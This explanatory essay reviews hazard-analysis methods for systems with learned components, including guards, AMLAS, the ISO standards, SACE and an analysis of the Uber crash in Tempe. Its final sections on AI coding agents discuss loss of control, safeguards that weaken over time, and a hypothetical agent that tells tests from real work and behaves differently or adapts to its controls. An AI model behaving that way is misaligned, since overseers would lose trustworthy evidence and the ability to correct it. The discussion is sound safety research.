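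Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA, but they evaluated their own method. They compared it with other researchers' STPA of an emergency braking system and judged that STPA had identified hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively". They did not count the hazards or check whether the causes were real. They also rated DeepSTPA as high in cost and difficulty and STPA as low. A larger diagram produces more entries. The study gives good reason to include development in an analysis, but it does not show that looking at the layers helps analysts find actual causes of error.

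None of this work had answered the question by June 2025, when Bloomfield and Rushby revised their report and still listed new methods of hazard analysis suited to AI first among their research recommendations.

### What can interpretability contribute?

Interpretability researchers try to find out what the numbers inside a trained network represent. If they succeeded with the detector, they might find the conditions that hazard analysts have to leave as "unknown". In their 2025 revision, Bloomfield and Rushby still thought this work fell short of what assurance needs. Much of the recent research concerns language models, so it is unclear how much will apply to a car's camera.

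Even partial understanding could help analysts decide what to test. Suppose researchers find a group of neurons in the detector that responds to glare and seems to suppress the detection of lorries. They can change the activity of those neurons and see whether the output changes. If it does, testers can collect images of lorries in low sun and measure how many the detector misses.

This could save much testing. In the earlier example, 1% of encounters were in low sun, and the detector missed 1 lorry in 20 then, so low-sun misses made up 1 in 2,000 of all encounters. Testers who chose encounters at random would need about 6,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one such miss, but only about 60 if they tested in low sun alone. The measured miss rate would be valid even if the researchers had misunderstood the neurons, because it comes from the tests.

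It is much harder to use interpretability to show that a hazard is absent. To claim that the detector never relies on the background, for example, researchers would have to account for everything that affects its output. Suppose they can explain its answers for 999 lorries out of 1,000, and the safety requirement allows it to miss 1 in 10,000. The unexplained cases are then ten times as common as the allowed misses, so every dangerous miss could be among them. An explanation that covers nearly all of a network's behaviour may therefore provide little evidence about rare failures.

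Because retraining can rearrange a network's internals, researchers would also have to repeat at least part of this work for each new version.

### Trusting the learned component less

Bloomfield and Rushby propose to avoid explaining the network in such detail by adding a guard, a separate component that checks the running system and steps in if it is about to do something unsafe. Engineers then don't have to prove that the learned component behaves safely in all circumstances, because the guard only has to check the circumstances that arise. If the guard is simple enough, they can verify it by conventional means.

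A guard works well when it can get the information it needs without machine learning. Suppose a drone is safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can determine where the drone is, and a conventional guidance system can take over if the drone reaches the boundary, regardless of why the learned controller was about to leave. Designers can also change the task to make a guard possible, for example by running a driverless shuttle on its own track instead of a shared road.

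A guard for a car has to know what is on the road, and a conventional program can build only a crude picture of it. If the guard uses the learned component's picture instead, it will share that component's mistakes. It can stop the car from steering into a pedestrian whom the system has detected, but not one whom the system has missed. Bloomfield and Rushby compare seven designs, and this problem accounts for much of the difference between them. The main options are:

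| Guard | Can it catch an obstacle the main system missed? | Can engineers verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the main system's picture of the road | No | They can verify its rules but not its picture |
| Uses a separate learned component | Often | No, because it may share the main system's blind spots |
| Uses simple sensors and conventional software | Yes, within its limited range of hazards | Yes |

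They favour combining these. Two different learned systems would contribute to one picture of the road, a guard would check planned actions against it, and a simple backup would brake in an emergency. Nuclear plants have similar layers of protection. One system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if that fails. The second system is useful even without strong proof that it works, because it makes disruptive emergency shutdowns less frequent.

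The simple backup limits what the car can do. If the backup can reliably detect an obstacle at distance d and the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second squared, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

v = √(2 × 8 × d).

This ignores the delay before the brakes take hold. With a range of 10 metres, the car must stay below about 13 metres per second, or 46 kilometres an hour. With 30 metres, it can travel at up to 79 kilometres an hour, still well below the speed of the traffic in the example. The car maker would have to extend the backup's range, slow every car, or accept that at full speed the backup will reduce the force of some collisions without preventing them.

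Emergency braking also covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. They also report tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic braking had some success against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at junctions.

The York guide words could help analysts check which errors a guard does not cover. An emergency braking guard can respond to a missed lorry, but it cannot stop the car braking when the detector mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, because it can only add braking. The designers could require the detector and a radar to agree before the car brakes hard. That would prevent many false alarms, but the car would miss every lorry that either of them missed. If each misses 1 in 1,000 lorries and they never miss the same one, the car misses 1 in 500. If either could trigger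 braking alone, the car would miss fewer lorries but would brake for the false alarms of both.

The main system and its guard can also conflict. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car that correctly identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The guard detects only an unknown obstruction and brakes hard. An additional safety system might have changed lanes earlier as a precaution. They conclude that engineers have to design the layers together, so adding a guard creates new interactions to analyse.

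Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest building perception around prediction. The system keeps an up-to-date model of the road, predicts what its sensors should register next and investigates any large difference, whereas most systems start with an image and work out what is in it. If a car ahead suddenly disappears from view, the system might infer that something has come between them, such as a white lorry that it failed to distinguish from the clouds. It could then look for the lorry and start to slow down. The system can thus detect some of its own mistakes, though Bloomfield and Rushby expect this approach to justify only modest confidence.

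They also recommend monitoring small violations that may warn of serious ones, such as a car passing within one metre of a pedestrian. On the motorway, each car could record how far away a parked lorry was when the detector first reported it. If the detector usually reports lorries at 150 metres, those it reports at only 70 metres deserve attention even though the cars stop in time. Late reports would probably be far more common than complete misses, so the car maker could learn sooner that they cluster in low sun. These records would not reveal a type of lorry that the detector never reports.

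### What AMLAS and the ISO standards require

Engineers also need to know what evidence about a learned component others will accept. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published guidance called *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS). It covers the component's safety requirements, data, training, testing and deployment, and explains how to argue at each stage that the component is safe enough. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) stresses that, under this guidance, safety claims about a component are meaningful only within a particular system and use.

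AMLAS therefore depends on an earlier hazard analysis. The detector's developers might have to show that it finds 9,999 of every 10,000 parked lorries from at least 60 metres away, but somebody must first work out that the car needs this. Molloy and McDermid knew of no method for deriving such requirements for perception systems, so they designed their guide words for this purpose.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has three relevant documents for cars. They deal with different reasons why the detector might not stop the car:

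| Document | Main concern | A question about the motorway |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Hazards from electronics or software that malfunction | What happens if the camera loses power? |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from a function that is not good enough even when nothing is broken | In which conditions does a working detector miss a lorry? |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | The contribution of AI components to both kinds of hazard | Do the training and test data include enough lorries in low sun? |

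ISO 26262 suits the camera's power supply better than the network. When the detector misses a lorry in low sun, no part has broken and no programmer has made an identifiable mistake. ISO 21448 addresses this case. Under it, developers look for weaknesses in the specification or performance of a function and for the conditions that trigger them, but they still need a way to find those conditions. Molloy and McDermid doubted in 2022 whether methods of this kind could cope with increasingly complex systems.

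ISO/PAS 8800 is the most specific to learned components. It covers their safety requirements, data, design, testing and monitoring after release, and calls for an argument that brings the evidence together. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs. ISO must turn such a specification into a full standard or withdraw it within six years. ISO 21448 began as a specification in 2019 and later became a full standard.

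In April 2023, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* reported that the industry had not agreed which methods were sufficient to evaluate a learned component. It also described a continuing debate about whether anyone could make a convincing safety argument for camera-based obstacle detection in automated cars. ISO/PAS 8800 has since given car makers a common list of topics to cover, but it does not supply the evidence for a safety argument.

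The same 2023 paper cites an earlier project that produced a convincing argument for a learned component. The developers chose a simple task and a simple type of machine learning, which let them establish the relevant properties of the component and its surroundings with high certainty. A car maker could follow that example for a component that uses a few sensor readings to determine whether the road is wet, but not for a detector that has to recognise any obstacle from millions of pixels.

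## How should a system with both kinds of risk be analysed?

Guidance such as AMLAS assumes that somebody has already worked out what the whole system needs from its learned component. But an analyst of the whole system needs to know how often that component is wrong. One way out of this circle is to assume a limit on the component's errors, analyse the system on that basis and then check the assumption. A joint procedure along these lines could have four steps:

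1. Analyse the interactions, treating the learned component as a box whose output can be wrong in certain listed ways. Work out how often each error can happen before the system becomes too dangerous.
2. Test whether the component stays within those limits.
3. Check whether the rest of the system changes the inputs the component receives. If so, test the component again on the changed inputs.
4. If the component exceeds a limit, change the design. After any change, go back to the first step.

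STPA, HAZOP and simulation can be used for the first step, and statistical testing for the second. The third step addresses the possibility that a detector may miss more obstacles during a traffic wave than in free-flowing traffic. Combining the three steps is a proposal rather than an established method, so the case for it depends on how well it works on examples.

### Setting limits for false alarms

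Suppose that once in every 10,000 vehicle-hours, the detector in the motorway example makes a car brake for an obstacle that is not there. A person who drives for an hour a day would experience this about once in 27 years. But 1,000 cars on the road together accumulate 1,000 vehicle-hours every hour, so one of them would brake for nothing every 10 hours on average.

If that car stops completely, a car 47 metres behind will hit it, because the cruise controller brakes too gently. Suppose the car maker will accept one such collision in 10 million vehicle-hours, and that half of all false alarms happen with another car that close behind. The detector can then have at most one false alarm in 5 million vehicle-hours, but its actual rate is 500 times higher.

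The designers can relax this limit by changing another part of the system. Suppose they add the radio signal that makes a car brake as hard as the car ahead, and the signal fails 1 time in 1,000. A collision now requires a false alarm, a car close behind and a failed signal. If F is the number of false alarms per vehicle-hour,

F × 1/2 × 1/1,000 ≤ 1/10,000,000.

This allows one false alarm in 5,000 vehicle-hours, and the detector has half that many.

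A false alarm that lasts only half a second is harder to judge. It takes about 4 metres per second off the car's speed, and the cruise controller then brings the car back to 30. Without the radio signal, the cruise controller's formula gives roughly these results for the cars behind:

| Car | Largest slowdown (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| The car that brakes | 4 |
| 1st follower | 1.4 |
| 10th follower | 0.7 |
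| 20th follower | 2 |
| 40th follower | 9 |

The sudden part of the disturbance fades from car to car, but a slow part survives, and each car enlarges it by up to 10%. The disturbance therefore seems to die out at first, and an engineer who tested a short false alarm in a line of ten cars would conclude that it was harmless. In a longer line, under the formula, cars come to a stop before the 60th follower. A better detector would make this rarer, but retuning the cruise controller to make the line stable would remove the problem.

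### Testing the detector against its limits

With the radio signal in place, the developers have to show that the detector raises no more than one false alarm in 5,000 vehicle-hours. At the detector's actual rate, they can expect about ten in 100,000 vehicle-hours of driving. That result would rule out, at 95% confidence, a true rate above about 17 per 100,000 vehicle-hours, or one in 5,900. A thousand cars could complete this test in 100 hours each, although the developers would need to spread those hours over different roads, seasons and times of day.

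Without the radio signal, the developers would need 15 million vehicle-hours with no false alarms, but this detector would produce about 1,500 in that time. The analysis of interactions therefore determines both what result the developers need from the test and whether the test is feasible.

The calculation also assumes that the radio fails independently of the detector. Suppose bridge shadows cause most false alarms, and the same bridges weaken the signal so that the radio fails 1 time in 20. The collision rate would then be close to 25 times the accepted level. An analyst who could read the detector's weights might see that bridge shadows affect its output. Since she can't, she has to suspect it or notice during the tests that the false alarms cluster near bridges.

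### When one error creates the conditions for another

When a false alarm stops a car, the detectors of other cars have to recognise a stationary vehicle in the lane. The radio signal prevents the immediate collision, but it does so by stopping the cars behind as well.

Suppose each false stop leaves a car standing long enough for another to arrive at full speed after the radio signal has ended. The arriving car depends on its own detector. If that detector misses 1 stationary vehicle in 1,000, the collision rate is

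1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million vehicle-hours.

This is already the highest rate the car maker was willing to accept. The true rate may be higher, because the stopped car is in the same odd light that confused the first detector, and the arriving car runs the same software. If the detector misses 1 in 100 stationary vehicles in that light, the rate is ten times too high. A test on ordinary parked lorries would not reveal this, because the dangerous scenes occur where the system has just failed.

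The analyst therefore has to go back to the first step. The designers could keep the radio signal on while a car is standing still. They could also require a radar to confirm each obstacle, but the system would then miss more obstacles. Either change needs another round of analysis. A team can reasonably stop when a round no longer changes any limit, though the procedure covers only the errors and connections that somebody has listed.

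### The Uber crash in Tempe

The Uber crash of March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, is a real case. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed it from the car's recorded data. The car, a modified Volvo with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, was travelling at about 45 miles per hour when its sensors first detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

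The software gave her a series of labels and predicted a path for each:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
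| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each new label erased the record of where she had been. When a label lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software treated her as travelling along the road, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have helped, because the software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

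When the software changed the label to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before the collision, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact and still had room to stop. It needed about 42 metres, even though Uber had limited its automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. When the software detected the emergency, only about 22 metres remained.

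The system then held back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but it did not alert her until that second had passed. Even then it planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not merely make it less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. Immediate braking within Uber's limits would have reduced this only to about 35, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. Without that limit, the impact speed would have been about 17. The one-second delay therefore mattered less than the earlier failure to predict the woman's path.

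Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre, Thatcham Research, got similar results with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

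The operator had been looking down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. Uber had put two people in each test car until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

### Which links were opacity and which were interaction?

| Link in the accident | Kind of risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The labels kept changing | Opacity | An analyst could not derive from the design which scenes would cause this |
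| A new label erased the record of movement | Interaction | A readable rule turned a changing label into a lost prediction |
| The software did not expect people to cross there | Neither | An engineer could have found this gap by reading the design |
| The software held back hard braking | Interaction | The design relied on an operator who received no warning |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Interaction | The two systems could interfere with each other |
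| The operator was looking down | Interaction | People tend to stop watching a system that seldom needs them |

The first row assumes that a learned component produced the labels, which seems likely. Opacity also influenced the decision to hold back braking. Uber was worried about false alarms. If its engineers could have listed the scenes that caused them, they might have held back braking only in those scenes.

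The worry about needless braking was reasonable. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Needless braking would cause this kind of accident, although cars with human drivers are also hit from behind.

The gap in the third row should have been easy to find. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained its operators for this but had not put that knowledge into the software.

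In the first step of the joint procedure, an analyst who listed a change of label as a possible error could have required the software to keep its record of an object's movements when the label changed, as Uber did after the crash. The second step would have been to measure how often labels changed for people with bicycles at night.

The third step applies to the operator as well as the software. When a system drives well for hours, its supervisor has little reason to watch, so a test of her reactions during training would overestimate how well she reacts later. The NTSB calls this inattention automation complacency and found that Uber had not done enough to prevent it.

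After the crash, Uber simulated the same events with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, and because it had changed several things at once, the result does not show which change mattered most. Sorting the causal links in a known accident is also much easier than finding them beforehand.

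### Looking beyond the vehicle

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Contributing factors include Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, which the investigators traced to an inadequate safety culture, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. A diagram of the car's sensors, software and brakes would leave out both organisations.

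The Safer Complex Systems framework, which Burton and colleagues developed for a programme led by the Royal Academy of Engineering, is meant to bring such factors into the analysis. It traces how the causes of complexity lead to consequences and then to systemic failures. Analysts look for these at three levels, which are governance (including laws and standards), management, and the technical system and its users. They also look for controls, which reduce the risk, and exacerbating factors, which increase it.

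The framework treats uncertainty about machine learning as an exacerbating factor, which can worsen the consequences of complexity or weaken the controls. This fits the Tempe crash well because the changing labels were dangerous largely through the rest of the system's response to them. It fits less well when a learned detector misses a parked lorry on an empty road, because that error is enough to cause the collision. Burton and colleagues intend the framework to supplement existing safety analyses, so a team would still need another method for that case.

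They also describe the Uber system's technical shortcomings and the operator's behaviour as emergent properties that arose partly from poor management and governance. This description usefully draws attention to the decision to put the car on the road. But if analysts call everything emergent, they may overlook the need to test the component that produced the labels.

The framework is more helpful when the rules interact. On some British motorways, a red X above a lane means drivers must leave it. When Burton and colleagues examined proposals for automated lane-keeping systems, the rules for those systems did not mention the sign or require a car to be able to change lanes. A car could therefore obey its rules and stay in a closed lane, and human drivers who saw it might follow. One proposed remedy is to have roadside equipment coordinate the cars, but the necessary connections would create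 new security risks.

The researchers used the framework to organise what investigators had already discovered about the Tempe crash, so the example does not show whether the framework would have helped anyone foresee it. They describe the framework as an early version that includes only the broadest connections between its elements.

### SACE and the decisions of one vehicle

Engineers who need a more detailed process can use the University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026). Its eight stages run from defining where a system will operate, through finding hazardous scenarios and setting safety requirements, to verifying the finished system. Engineers return to earlier stages when they find something new, and use AMLAS for the machine-learning components.

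To find hazardous scenarios, analysts take each decision the system makes and compare the actual state of the world with the state recorded in the system. Applied to the motorway, this gives a table like the following:

| Obstacle in the lane? | Obstacle recorded by the car? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Brake hard | Safe if the car behind can also stop |
| Yes | No | Continue | The car hits the obstacle |
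| No | Yes | Brake hard | The car behind may hit it |
| No | No | Continue | Safe |

In a similar example from the guidance, a car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who is not there, and another car runs into the back of it.

In SACE, a hazardous scenario consists of what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. A mistake in the system's record of the world is a possible cause of the scenario, not part of it. An analyst can therefore define the hazard "the car brakes hard on a clear road with another car close behind" without knowing why the detector was wrong. The first two steps of the joint procedure divide the work in much the same way.

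SACE would also have exposed a weakness in the motorway's cruise controller. One of SACE's sample requirements requires an automated car to keep far enough back to react if the car in front brakes suddenly. A car that follows at 47 metres and brakes only gently does not meet this requirement.

Another stage covers what happens when a system leaves the conditions it was designed for. The system may have to detect this indirectly. In one example, a car uses the speed setting of its automatic windscreen wipers to judge whether the rain is too heavy. The motorway's car maker could deal with low sun in a similar way, by calculating where the sun is from the date, the time and the car's position and direction. The car could then slow down whenever the sun is low and ahead, without relying on the detector to measure its own reliability. This would work only for conditions that testers had already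 linked to missed detections.

SACE focuses on one autonomous system at a time, including its encounters with others, but Hawkins and colleagues do not explicitly address the extra risks when several work together. The table above suggests why these risks are difficult to analyse. With two possible answers in each of the first three columns, one car has 8 combinations, two cars have 64, and forty have about 10³⁶. An analyst looking for a traffic wave would do better to simulate the line of cars. SACE also covers only work done before a system enters service, so monitoring afterwards needs a separate process.

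### Teams of AI agents

The same questions arise when AI agents work together on a computer task. If agents that were meant to work separately began to coordinate, testing each agent alone would not show how the group behaves.

The joint procedure suggests a way to separate the failures of individual agents from those of the team. Suppose five agents handle a task in sequence, and each gets its own step right 95% of the time when tested alone. If their errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the team should succeed in

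0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

of tasks. If it succeeds in only 59%, the individual tests have failed to predict 18 percentage points of the failures.

Researchers could then record the inputs each agent received from the others and test it alone on those. If each agent's success rate falls to 90%, the team's expected success rate is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which accounts for the whole shortfall. The agents would be making more mistakes because the other agents' outputs were harder to use than the original test material. If each agent's success rate stayed at 95%, the researchers would look for another cause, perhaps lost messages or errors that several agents share.

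### Three methods applied to AI coding agents

The organisation around the agents can also create hazards. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined loss of control at an AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They constructed a typical company from published documents rather than studying a particular one, and assumed that it already had monitoring, human review and restrictions on access.

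They used STPA, FRAM and STECA (systems-theoretic early concept analysis). STECA is related to STPA but works from an early description of who is supposed to control what.

| Method | What it examined | What it revealed about governance |
|---|---|---|
| STECA | Published safety policies and laws | Some responsibilities have no named owner |
| STPA | Commands and feedback between the oversight team, the engineer, the agent and the software | A correct decision can come too late to help |
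| FRAM | Ordinary variation in six activities, such as writing and reviewing code | Safeguards can weaken gradually although nothing has failed |

STECA produced about 50 findings. The published documents described technical safeguards such as monitoring and access controls in some detail, but rarely identified who keeps the policies behind them up to date. They identified who could widen an AI system's use but not who could narrow it. Companies may have assigned these responsibilities privately, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, but outsiders cannot check unpublished arrangements.

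Using STPA, the researchers identified eight hazards. One is that a company's safeguards may not match the abilities of the model it uses. An oversight team might correctly decide to stop an agent, but too late, because the warning was delayed or approval was slow. As with the motorway's radar, the system can respond too slowly even when every part works.

FRAM revealed four ways safeguards might weaken. One is that the same pressure weakens several of them at once. Suppose the number of code changes grows by 10% a month while reviewers' working hours stay the same. After a year there are about 3.1 times as many changes, so each gets less than a third of the original review time. If the company also relaxes its monitoring to reduce alerts, then review and monitoring, which seemed independent, have weakened for the same reason.

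The second is that a new model may be installed overnight while the safeguards remain set for the old one, so the joint procedure has to start again after a change. The third is that reviewers who read an agent's explanation alongside its code may check the explanation rather than judge the code independently.

The fourth is a clear example of a system that changes its component's inputs. The agent reads existing code before it writes more, so its own past work gradually becomes the standard for new work. Suppose a company replaces 5% of its code each month and the agent writes 80% of the replacements. Starting from none, the agent's share after n months is

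0.8 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ),

which is about 37% after one year and 57% after two. If the code includes the tests that are supposed to catch the agent's mistakes, those tests may come to share its blind spots. An evaluation of the agent on code written by people would become less informative as the share grew.

### How far can these results be trusted?

Carlucci and colleagues conclude that all three methods produced findings that an analysis of the model alone would not have. That is true but unsurprising, since they applied the methods to the organisation rather than the model. The study does not show that the hazards occur in practice, and it does not rank them, because outsiders lack the necessary data. This lack of data affects FRAM most, since it is meant for studying how people actually work and the researchers had only descriptions of how they are supposed to work.

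The researchers also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios and patterns, and describe the results as candidates rather than a complete list. They discarded two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. Reporting the discarded patterns is good practice because it shows that the methods can also produce entries not worth keeping.

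The study supports one of the earlier doubts about FRAM. FRAM's usual guidance says that technical activities vary little, which is wrong for an AI agent, so the researchers had to set it aside. Opacity is still a problem after that correction, because knowing whether safeguards match an agent's abilities requires measuring those abilities, and none of the three methods does that.

FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and it is not designed for an agent that deliberately adapts to the controls on it. The joint procedure has a similar weakness, because its second step relies on a component behaving in use as it did in the tests. The motorway's detector gives the same output for the same image whether or not anyone is testing it. But an agent that could distinguish a test from real work might behave differently in each, and the limits set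 in the first step would then be based on unreliable evidence.

Because safeguards can weaken over time, Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies regularly report which safeguards they have and how well those safeguards are working. Useful measures include the time between a warning and a response, the number of changes per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Some of these figures could be sensitive, so the researchers suggest publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.
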